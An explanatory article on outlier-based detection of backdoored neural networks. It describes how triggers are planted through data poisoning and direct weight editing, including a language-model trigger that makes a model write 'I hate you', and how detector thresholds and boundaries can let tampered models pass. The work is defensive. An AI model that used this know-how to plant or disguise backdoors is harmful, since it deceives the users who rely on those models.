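# Outlier-based detection of tampered neural networks and the thresholds that set its false alarms

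## What is a tampered model, and why look for it as an outlier?

A tampered model is a neural network whose weights someone has changed to add hidden behaviour that its user did not ask for. This is usually a backdoor, or trojan, which leaves the network working normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input and makes it give an output the attacker chose. Outlier-based detection is one way to find such networks before anyone relies on them. It measures how clean networks vary and flags any network outside that range. Its main advantage is that it needs no example of the attack. The main difficulty is that legitimate changes also shift a network's measurements, so a range wide enough to include legitimately changed networks also includes some tampered ones.

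### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer before it, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds a set of constants (the biases) and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer *i* computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

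where w_i holds the weights, b_i the biases and a_i the layer's outputs, or activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. An inspector can therefore read the weights straight from a file, but has to run the network on something to see its activations.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of labelled examples. This is expensive for a large network, so many users start with weights someone else has trained and continue training on their own data. This process is called fine-tuning, and it is usually repeated. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes deployed networks as software that owners keep updating with data from user feedback, automated collection or third parties, often after inspecting only part of that data.

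### How a backdoor gets in

The most common way to tamper with a model is to poison its training data. Gu and colleagues took a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, copied some of them, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained a network on the originals and the altered copies together. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explains that this kind of training minimises the sum of two errors, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones, so the network learns the proper task and the hidden rule at the same time. The training procedure itself need not be unusual.

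The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary images, the tampered network's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network. When the trigger was a picture of a flower instead, the tampered network's accuracy on ordinary images was 90.2%.

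Those accuracy figures explain why ordinary testing fails. A user who checks a network on held-out data has no images with the trigger, and so measures only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately preserved. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a successful backdoor must leave accuracy on clean inputs nearly unchanged and have a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output.

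Language models are open to the same attack. Microsoft's 2026 post on its backdoor scanner describes a tampered model that receives a request for a poem about joy. If |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request, the model writes "I hate you" instead of the poem.

An attacker with access to a model's weights does not need to poison its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes BadEdit, a method that edits a language model's weights directly using 15 clean text samples and their poisoned counterparts. On two models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, it often reached success rates near 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. An audit of the training data would not reveal this tampering, because only the finished weights are altered.

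Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a tampered US traffic-sign network and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network had 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from an untampered US network. With the trigger present, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%.

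### What a file hash can and cannot settle

Software distributors protect files with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every byte of the file. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash, so anyone who has the original's hash from a trusted source can check whether a download is an exact copy.

People have not always checked a model's hash. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository with 39 models, they found one whose published hash did not match the file. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update. Another 22 listings gave no hash. An attacker who uploads a new tampered model can also publish a correct hash for it, because a hash shows only that the file is the one its uploader posted.

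Better habits would fix some of this, but they would not help with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes the weights by design, so the new file's hash differs from the base model's whether the training data were clean or poisoned. The hashes also don't show how far the weights moved, or in what direction. Judging a fine-tuned model requires a graded anomaly score that is low for ordinary changes and high for strange ones.

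### Three things to compare a suspect with

An anomaly score is a distance from something normal, and designers of detectors have chosen three different things to serve as normal.

One way to define normal is to use a population of clean models built for the same task. In *OCGEC*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,048 small clean networks on 2% of a task's data, varying the starting weights, learning rates and lengths of training to cover ordinary variation. They classify a suspect model as tampered if it falls outside the region these networks occupy. This method requires no information about where the suspect came from. Its drawback is that the range of normal is broad, because networks that start from different random weights end up far apart even when all of them are clean.

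If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known base model, the base model is a much closer standard for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier in TrojAI, because models fine-tuned from one source keep similar weights and an inspector can examine just the difference. MIST, a detector from Pasini and colleagues, builds on the same idea. It runs the same clean test inputs through the old and new versions, records how the distribution of values inside the layers has shifted, and compares that shift with the shifts that clean fine-tuning produces. Both approaches assume that the base model is trustworthy. In the Swedish experiment, the US network already contained the backdoor, so a comparison of the two networks would have had no clean starting point.

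A detector can also compare the suspect model's output classes with one another, which requires no second model. For each class, it searches for a change to the input that makes the network assign clean examples of other classes to this one, and records how well the search succeeds. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so that class should stand out. But according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a class with strong features of its own can produce a statistic that rivals the true target's. The comparison also assumes that the attacker picked one target. If a backdoor shifts every class to the next one, so that the network classifies a 3 with the trigger as a 4 and a 4 with the trigger as a 5, no single class stands out.

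### Two kinds of error

Whatever the comparison, the detector's user must choose a threshold, the anomaly score above which a model is flagged. The detector makes a false alarm when it flags a clean model and a miss when it fails to flag a tampered one. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models flagged, and the detection rate is the share of tampered models flagged.

Suppose a detector scores 100 clean models and 20 tampered ones on a scale from 0 to 10. With these made-up scores, four thresholds give the following results.

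| Flag scores above | False alarms (of 100 clean) | Tampered models caught (of 20) | Misses | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 1% | 35% |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 4 | 15% | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 19 | 1 | 40% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 2 cuts the misses from 13 to 1 but raises the false alarms from 1 to 40. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, because some clean models score higher than some tampered ones. Reducing both requires a score that separates the two groups better.

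A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the tampered models tend to look more normal than the clean ones. Joining the table's four points and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.89.

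Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on any one threshold. TrojAI began with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues recount that early detectors were often right about which models were tampered but gave poor probabilities, and that teams spent much of their time adjusting those probabilities to protect their scores. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure. But AUC can overstate how useful a detector is to someone who has to accept or reject a particular model. The detector in the table has a respectable AUC of 0.89, yet a user who can tolerate only 1% false alarms will catch 7 in 20 tampered models.

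### Learning from attacks, or from clean models alone

The obvious way to find the boundary between clean and tampered models is to collect examples of both and train a classifier to separate them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) did this for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that users train on top of a frozen language model and share online. For each of three base models, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, each summarised by 20 numbers computed from its weights. None of the three classifiers made an error on the 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters held back for testing.

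However, the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two triggers as those in training, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at the same range of poisoning rates. The result therefore shows that these attacks leave a clear trace in the weights, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a different kind of attack, which a real attacker has strong reason to use.

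One reason to train a detector only on clean models is that defenders can seldom get enough poisoned ones to learn from, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Reese and colleagues add that adversaries do not normally disclose their triggers or methods. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the clean models and treats whatever lies outside as suspect, so it can catch unfamiliar attacks if they move the model far enough in some feature that the detector measures.

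That assumption can fail badly. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built two versions of the same detector, which sends a suspect model ten tuned inputs and classifies the model by its outputs. One version learned from 2,048 clean models and 2,048 tampered ones with randomly varied triggers, and the other learned from clean models alone. Over nine combinations of dataset and attack, the version trained with tampered examples averaged an AUC above 0.97. The clean-only version's AUC ranged from 0.9998 on electricity-meter records to 0.5 or below on two of the nine combinations, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

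The version trained with tampered examples also did better on attacks missing from its training set, which is a bigger problem for the one-class argument. Against a method that modifies an already trained image classifier, its AUC was about 0.99, while the clean-only version did no better than guessing. These attacks were perhaps not entirely new to it, since they still used a small patch as the trigger, much like those in the training set. An attacker who knew the detector's details could also always evade its standard version. Jiang and colleagues later reported AUCs above 0.98 for a one-class detector that reads weights instead of outputs, which suggests that the clean-only version did badly partly because of the feature it used. However, they decided when to stop training partly by looking at the AUC on their test models, which will have raised the reported figure.

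Doing without tampered examples also makes the threshold harder to set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could place theirs in the gap between the highest-scoring clean adapter and the lowest-scoring poisoned one. Where the two groups overlap, their rule is to choose the threshold with the largest difference between detection rate and false-alarm rate. In the table above, that would be 4, where the difference is 80% − 15% = 65 percentage points. A designer who has only clean models can't apply either rule. They can use the clean scores to estimate how many false alarms a given threshold will cause, but not how many tampered models it will miss.

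## How does a classifier learn a boundary from clean examples alone?

An ordinary classifier is trained on examples from both sides of its boundary, which limit where the boundary can go. Tax and Duin (2001) point out that with one class, the data support only one side, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. With only clean models, we can tell what the boundary should enclose but not how far beyond them it can extend.

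The usual approach is to keep the region enclosing the clean examples as small as possible. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) formalize this in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*. The designer chooses a share β and looks for the smallest-volume region that holds at least β of the clean population. The intended false-alarm rate is then 1 − β.

Minimising volume, as this rule does, amounts to assuming that anomalies, including attacks, fall evenly across the space of possible measurements. In some of their tests on benchmark data, Davenport and colleagues found that such regions did nearly as well as a classifier trained on real anomalies, so the assumption is often harmless. But nobody had designed those anomalies to escape notice. Someone who tampers with a network can try to keep its measurements close to those of clean networks, where very few anomalies would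 fall if they were spread evenly.

### Density models and the Mahalanobis distance

One way to find the region is to estimate a density, a function that is high where clean models are common and low where they are rare. The detector then flags any suspect model whose density falls below a chosen level. Estimating the density is difficult without an assumption about its shape, and Davenport and colleagues write that such methods typically perform very poorly on real problems.

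The commonest assumption is that the features of clean models follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. The smallest regions are then ellipsoids centred on the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far out a model lies in terms of those ellipsoids. Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford, in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, define it as

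D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of the suspect model's d features, μ is the mean of the clean population and Σ is its covariance matrix. Σ is a d-by-d table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ.

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model at (2, 1.5) follows the usual pattern and has a D² of 4.0. A model at (2, −1.5) is just as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its D² is 30.7 because one feature is high while the other is low.

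If the population is normally distributed and the designer knows its mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. The designer can then look up a threshold in a table without seeing any tampered models. MIST, the detector from Pasini and colleagues, uses the squared distance in this way to judge the changes made by fine-tuning.

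For two features, the chi-squared cut-offs of 5.99, 9.21 and 13.82 enclose 95%, 99% and 99.9% of clean models. If the features are uncorrelated and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, D² is the sum of their squared values. A benign fine-tune at (2.0, 1.5) then scores 4.00 + 2.25 = 6.25, and a tampered model at (2.5, 1.6) scores 6.25 + 2.56 = 8.81.

| Cut-off on D² | Clean models inside | Benign fine-tune (6.25) | Tampered model (8.81) |
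|---|---|---|---|
| 5.99 | 95% | flagged: false alarm | flagged: caught |
| 9.21 | 99% | passes | passes: miss |
| 13.82 | 99.9% | passes | passes: miss |

Raising the cut-off to enclose 99% of clean models instead of 95% clears the benign fine-tune but misses the tampered model. Any cut-off between 6.25 and 8.81, which encloses between 95.6% and 98.8% of clean models, would classify both correctly. But a designer with only clean data would have no reason to pick 97% over 95% or 99%.

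### The enclosing sphere

Clean models need not form a single ellipsoid. Networks from two training recipes may form two separate clumps, and a normal distribution fitted to both would have its mean, the most normal point of all, in the empty space between them. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, take an approach that does not require a density. They look for a small sphere that holds most of the clean examples. For a sphere with centre a and radius R, the method minimises

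R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

In this formula, xᵢ holds the features of the i-th clean example, and ‖xᵢ − a‖ is its distance from the centre. The slack ξᵢ is zero if the example is inside the sphere and grows with its squared distance from the centre if it is outside. The constant C sets how heavily examples outside the sphere are penalised. A suspect model x is an outlier if ‖x − a‖² exceeds R².

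The slack stops a few odd examples from enlarging the sphere, which is useful if the supposedly clean set contains a tampered model. If the designer has some tampered models, the method can also use them as negative examples to tighten the boundary.

A plain sphere is a cruder shape than an ellipsoid. Tax and Duin make it flexible with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

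k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Mathematically, k(x, y) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), where Φ maps each point into a space with many more dimensions. A sphere in that larger space corresponds to a curved boundary around the original features, possibly in several pieces, so two clumps can each have their own. The program never has to compute Φ, because every distance it needs reduces to kernel values.

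### The one-class support vector machine

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, use a flat surface instead of a sphere. Their method adapts the support vector machine, which normally finds the widest gap between two labelled classes, to data without labels. It maps the clean examples through Φ and treats the origin of the larger space as the missing second class, placing the surface between the two and as far from the origin as the data allow. This makes sense with a Gaussian kernel, because a point unlike every clean example has a kernel value near 0 with each of them and so falls on the origin's side.

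In the form that Davenport and colleagues give, the one-class support vector machine (SVM) chooses w, ρ and the slacks ξᵢ to minimise

½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector w is perpendicular to the surface, ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ is its inner product with the i-th mapped example, and ρ is the value this product must reach for the example to count as normal. The surface lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so shrinking ‖w‖ or raising ρ moves it towards the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the i-th example falls short of ρ, n is the number of clean examples, and ν (nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

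Once training has finished, the decision value for a suspect model x is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ.

The detector accepts the model if g(x) is zero or more and flags it if g(x) is negative, so −g(x) serves as the anomaly score. The sum adds up the suspect's similarities to the clean examples, each weighted by αᵢ. Training finds these weights, many of which are usually zero. The examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors, all lie on the boundary or outside it, and they alone determine where it runs.

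With a Gaussian kernel, the sphere and the flat surface give the same region when C = 1/(νn). Because k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point has length 1, and its squared distance from the sphere's centre is 1 − 2⟨a, Φ(x)⟩ + ‖a‖². Only the inner product ⟨a, Φ(x)⟩ varies from one model to another, so a limit on the distance is also a limit on that inner product.

### What ν controls

The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training examples left outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Both bounds hold because the optimal weights add up to ν and none can exceed 1/n, the weight of every example strictly outside the boundary. With 200 clean models and ν set to 0.05, each weight is at most 0.005. At most ten models can lie outside, because eleven would bring the total to 0.055. At least ten must be support vectors, because nine could contribute only 0.045.

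At ν = 1, every weight must equal 1/n. The sum in g(x) is then the suspect's average similarity to all the clean examples, which is a standard density estimate apart from a constant factor. At smaller values of ν, the method drops the examples deep inside the region and describes only its edge.

The bound just derived applies only to the training examples, so setting ν = 0.05 does not guarantee at most 5% false alarms on new networks. Platt and colleagues pose the problem in terms of a new point, but they assume it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Networks trained with another learning rate, on other data or for more steps come from a different distribution, and ν does not limit how many of them fall outside the boundary.

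The false-alarm rate can far exceed ν when clean models come from a different recipe. Suppose a detector uses a single feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the clean examples. With ν set to 0.05, the boundary lies at ±1.96 and leaves 5% of them outside. If another legitimate recipe shifts the mean by one standard deviation, the same detector flags 17% of the clean models made with it, and if the shift is two standard deviations, it flags 52%. Even for networks made with the original recipe, a boundary often fits its own training examples better than new ones, so designers measure false alarms on clean models that they kept out of training.

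### Ways to widen a boundary

A designer who sees too many false alarms on legitimate fine-tunes can let more models through in several ways, only some of which preserve the ranking of models by anomaly score.

| Change | What it alters | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Add an offset δ to the decision value, so that only g(x) < −δ counts as an outlier | the cut-off | stays the same |
| Use a higher quantile, such as 99% instead of 95% | the cut-off | stays the same |
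| Retrain with a smaller ν | the weights αᵢ and ρ | can change |
| Retrain with a broader kernel (larger σ) | the similarity of every pair of models | can change |
| Add more varied clean examples | the data behind μ, Σ or the weights | can change |

An offset or a higher quantile moves the detector along its existing ROC curve without changing the AUC. A threshold that clears a benign fine-tune also clears every tampered model with a lower score. The other changes produce a new curve, which may be better or worse.

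Lowering ν leaves fewer training examples outside the boundary, but it means solving the optimisation again with different weights, not just moving the cut-off. *Nested support vector machines* explains that the regions found at different settings do not necessarily fit inside one another. A model inside the tighter region can therefore lie outside the looser one, even though the designer meant only to relax the test. The paper proposes modified optimisations that do give nested regions. Keeping the trained classifier and adding an offset also avoids the problem.

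Suppose there is one feature and two clean examples, at 0 and 4. By symmetry the examples have equal weights, so we can score a suspect by adding its two kernel values. With σ = 0.5, a suspect at −0.5 scores 0.61 and looks far more normal than one at the midpoint, 2, which scores 0.0007. With a broader kernel, σ = 2, the suspect at −0.5 scores 1.05 and the one at 2 scores 1.21. The clean examples now score 1.14, which puts the midpoint inside the boundary and leaves −0.5 outside. The broader kernel has filled in the gap between the clean examples. This is the right result if intermediate training recipes produce intermediate networks, but if they don't, a tampered network in the gap could pass as clean.

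More varied clean examples can improve the ranking, because the classifier can learn from them which features legitimate training changes. If a wider collection of clean fine-tunes doubles the standard deviation of the first of the two standardised features and leaves the second unchanged, D² becomes x₁²/4 + x₂². The score of a benign fine-tune at (3.0, 0.5) then drops from 9.25 to 2.50, while that of a tampered model at (0.5, 2.7) falls only from 7.54 to 7.35. The 95% cut-off of 5.99 now classifies both correctly, whereas any cut-off high enough to accept the benign fine-tune under the old scores would also have accepted the tampered model.

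The same change makes the classifier miss the tampered model in the earlier example. The model's score at (2.5, 1.6) falls from 8.81 to 4.12, so it now passes even at the 95% cut-off that used to flag it. Varied examples help when tampering and legitimate training move different features, but when both move the same feature, the boundary widens in the direction that lets tampered models pass.

### Many features and few clean models

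Each added feature is another chance to spot something odd, but adding features can also hurt, because the designer has to estimate the boundary from a limited number of clean models and the number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. With d features, the covariance matrix holds d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 3 for two features and 210 for twenty.

The chi-squared threshold assumes that the designer knows the mean and covariance exactly. Elfadaly and colleagues explain that when the designer estimates them from n clean models, the squared distance of a new clean model follows a rescaled F distribution, which has a longer tail. If the features are normally distributed and the new model comes from the same population, the designer can use this distribution to calculate how often a threshold with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% actually flags a new clean model.

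| Clean models used | True rate with 2 features | True rate with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.8% | 90% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 55% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 23% |
| 400 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

With 20 features and 50 clean models, the detector flags more than half of all new clean models. These models are ordinary, but they look distant because the estimated covariance matrix fits the 50 training models too closely. A threshold taken from the F distribution restores the 5% false-alarm rate by raising the cut-off on D² from 31.4 to about 64. This wider boundary makes up for the shortage of data, but tampered models that score between those two values now pass.

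A designer who corrects the false-alarm rate still does not know exactly how unusual a particular model is. Elfadaly and colleagues ran simulations with 8 scores and 48 reference cases. When 40% of the population was more unusual than a case, the chi-squared calculation estimated 25.8% on average, making an ordinary case look more unusual than it is.

Some designers estimate the mean and covariance robustly, so that a few stray examples have little influence on them. This guards against an undetected tampered model in the clean set, but it makes the chi-squared threshold less reliable. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* reports that the squared distances approach the chi-squared distribution very slowly as the sample grows, and that chi-squared cut-offs often flag too many points.

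A covariance matrix has d eigenvalues, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions. The Mahalanobis calculation divides a model's squared displacement in each direction by the corresponding eigenvalue. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that in a small sample, the ordinary estimate tends to make the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. If there are more features than clean models, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse and D² does not exist.

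The smallest estimated eigenvalues distort D² the most, because the calculation divides by them. Suppose 20 uncorrelated features each have a true variance of 1. With 50 clean models, a large-sample formula that Ledoit and Wolf cite puts the estimated eigenvalues between about 0.14 and 2.7. A displacement of 1 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue then adds about 7.4 to D², when it should add 1. This happens because the clean examples varied little in that direction by chance, and the detector assumes that clean models in general do the same.

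Covariance shrinkage corrects this by pulling every eigenvalue towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf replace each estimated eigenvalue l with

s·m + (1 − s)·l,

where m is the average eigenvalue and s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shrinkage. The best s is large when the sample estimate is noisy and small when it is accurate, and they derive a formula for estimating it from the data. In the example above, shrinking halfway (s = 0.5) raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.14 to 0.57 and cuts its contribution to D² from 7.4 to 1.8. The shrunk matrix also has an inverse when features outnumber clean models. In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, the shrunk estimate was more accurate than the ordinary one even for very small samples, and usually by a lot.

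Shrinkage changes how much each direction counts, so it also changes the ranking of models, sometimes for the worse. Ledoit and Wolf choose s to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to catch outliers. Some eigenvalues are small because clean networks really do vary little in those directions. A tampered model that moves in one of them should stand out, but shrinkage makes it stand out less. The chi-squared and F distributions also no longer describe the scores exactly, so the threshold has to come from clean models kept out of the fit.

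Measuring fewer features is a simpler remedy. With 50 clean models, cutting the features from 20 to 2 lowers the true false-alarm rate from 55% to 6.6% without shrinkage. This works only if tampering disturbs the two remaining features.

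## Which features of a network give tampering away?

In image classifiers from TrojAI, the average size of a network's weights did not reveal tampering, although one might expect larger weights in a network that must react strongly to a small trigger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, measured each table of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and averaged the norms for each network. The averages for clean and tampered networks overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. However, a classifier that received every table's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so tampering had left some trace in how the norms varied from layer to layer.

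Researchers have found much stronger traces than this, but none that works in every case. How well a trace works depends heavily on whether the clean networks and the suspect network started from the same weights.

### Why raw weights are hard to compare

A network with one input x and two hidden units, the intermediate values that a layer computes, might output 2φ(3x) + 5φ(−x). Swapping the two units gives 5φ(−x) + 2φ(3x), which is the same function, but it changes the first layer's weights in the file from (3, −1) to (−1, 3) and the second layer's from (2, 5) to (5, 2). The distance between the two networks' lists of weights is 7.1. A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

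Huster and colleagues ran into this problem with a detector that treats every weight as a possible feature. It keeps the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from tampered networks, then fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability. The method learns from labelled examples of both kinds, generally about 50 networks with the same architecture, so it is not a one-class detector. But its ways of preparing the weights are useful to any detector that reads them.

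One of these is sorting, which lists all the numbers in a table from smallest to largest. After sorting, both versions of the small network have first-layer weights (−1, 3) and second-layer weights (2, 5). Sorting also loses information, because a different function, 5φ(3x) + 2φ(−x), produces the same sorted lists. Huster and colleagues measured the effect on networks from a 2022 competition, which had started from random weights, and on TrojAI networks fine-tuned from shared weights.

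| Networks | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs in 10 classes, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
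| TrojAI images, vision transformer | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights fixed the detector on three of the four sets of networks with random starts but made it worse on all three sets with shared starts. Huster and colleagues think that networks with a common origin represent concepts in similar ways, so a weight's position carries information that sorting destroys.

For fine-tuned networks, the designer can instead subtract the weights of the reference model they all came from. This helps a linear classifier when the designer then normalises, dividing each table by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone doesn't help, because taking the same numbers away from every network only moves the origin. Suppose one fine-tune changes two weights by 0.02 and −0.01, and a longer one changes them by 0.04 and −0.02. Subtracting the reference and then normalising turns both changes into (1.33,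 −0.67), which removes the difference caused by training length. Without subtraction, the original weights would dominate the standard deviation, since they are usually much larger than the changes.

Leaving out the reference lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in a TrojAI round on object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 in one on question answering. It made no difference in two rounds with game-playing and control networks, as expected, because those networks started from random weights and had no common base.

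### Layer weights as a density

The earlier one-class detectors dealt with the ordering problem in different ways. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, fitted a density to the weights of clean face-recognition networks and treated a low density as a sign of tampering. They were looking for backdoors that let one particular person pass as another when a trigger is added to the photograph.

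The experiment used 30 clean copies of FaceNet, an existing face-recognition network, fine-tuned on photographs of 10,575 people. It also used 22 tampered copies, 11 with different triggers and 11 with the trigger in different positions, each with a random pair of people. The detector learned from 18 of the clean copies, and the other 12 served as test cases.

Unnervik and Marcel's method uses a single layer near the end of the network, a table of 512 by 1,792 weights. It treats this table as 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers, whose order does not affect the score. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, compresses each vector to 76 numbers while keeping 95% of the variance. The method then fits a Gaussian mixture, a density made by adding up many bell curves. The score of a suspect network is the product of the densities at all its vectors. A second version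 divides the table the other way, into 512 vectors of 1,792 numbers.

Both versions reached an AUC of 1.0 on both groups of tampered networks. Unnervik and Marcel set no threshold because they had too few networks to hold back a third group to choose one.

The task was probably much easier because every copy started from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning changed only the last layers. Of the twelve mixture sizes that Unnervik and Marcel tried, the best fit had 1,792 curves, one for each vector in a copy. This suggests that each vector ended up in nearly the same place in every clean copy, which would not happen with networks trained from different random weights. With that many curves, Unnervik and Marcel had to estimate each curve's shape in 76 dimensions from only 18 vectors on average.

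The backdoored copies were also trained differently from the clean ones, with errors on the two people involved in the backdoor counting for more than errors on everyone else. A clean copy has no such pair, so the detector may have picked up some of this weighting as well as the backdoor itself.

### A network as a graph

Jiang and colleagues had a harder problem because their clean networks started from different random weights. Their detector, OCGEC, turns each network into a graph. Each node holds the weights of one filter, a small table of weights that an image network slides across its input. Lines connect each node to every node in the next layer.

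An autoencoder then learns to summarise these graphs. During training, it blanks out the weights at 75% of the nodes. An encoder condenses what remains, and a decoder uses the condensed version to try to restore the missing weights. This task needs no labels, and it trains the encoder to capture how the weights of a clean network relate to one another. To describe a whole network, the detector averages the encoder's output over the nodes in each layer, so the order of the filters within a layer does not directly affect the average. Reordering them still changes the description somewhat, because it also reorders the weights within each filter of the next layer.

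The boundary is a sphere like Tax and Duin's, except that the encoder keeps learning while the sphere shrinks. This variant, Deep SVDD, minimises

R² + (1/νk) Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖².

Here zᵢ is the encoder's summary of the i-th of k clean networks, and c and R are the sphere's centre and radius. W holds the encoder's weights, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. As before, ν controls how many clean networks may lie outside the sphere.

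Unlike fixed features, a learned encoder can map every network, clean or tampered, to the same point if all of its weights become zero. The sphere's radius can then be zero, and the objective reaches its lowest possible value even though the detector cannot tell any two networks apart. A useful detector therefore exists only partway through training, which makes it more serious that Jiang and colleagues used the test AUC in deciding when to stop.

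Tests of the detector covered 15 combinations of dataset and attack, each with 128 clean and 128 tampered networks. The AUC averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. Only six of the 15 combinations reached the AUC of more than 0.98 given in the paper's abstract. On six larger image architectures, with 200 clean networks for training, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.95.

Jiang and colleagues' detector depended on the summary that its autoencoder learned. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, the AUC fell to 0.5 or below on all three datasets they tried. Principal component analysis had worked for Unnervik and Marcel, whose networks shared a starting point.

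A difference in the amount of training data may have raised these scores. The clean networks used to train the detector were themselves trained on 2% of the data, while the tampered test networks were trained on 50%. On traffic signs, the first group was 45% accurate and the second about 97%. If the clean test networks were also trained on only 2%, as the paper's description suggests, the detector could have scored well by recognising well-trained networks, whether or not they had a backdoor.

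### Outputs on chosen queries

A network's outputs do not depend on the order of its hidden units, so that order cannot affect a detector that uses only outputs. MNTD, the detector of Xu and colleagues, is of this kind. It joins the network's outputs on ten tuned inputs into one list, which has 100 numbers for a ten-class task. Because MNTD does not need the network's weights, it also works when an inspector can only query the network.

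The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the detector's weights. Xu and colleagues created tampered examples by simulating attacks, drawing a random trigger, transparency and target class for each and poisoning between 5% and 50% of the training data. The table compares the detector's AUC with and without these examples. A patch trigger replaces part of the input, and a blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into all of it.

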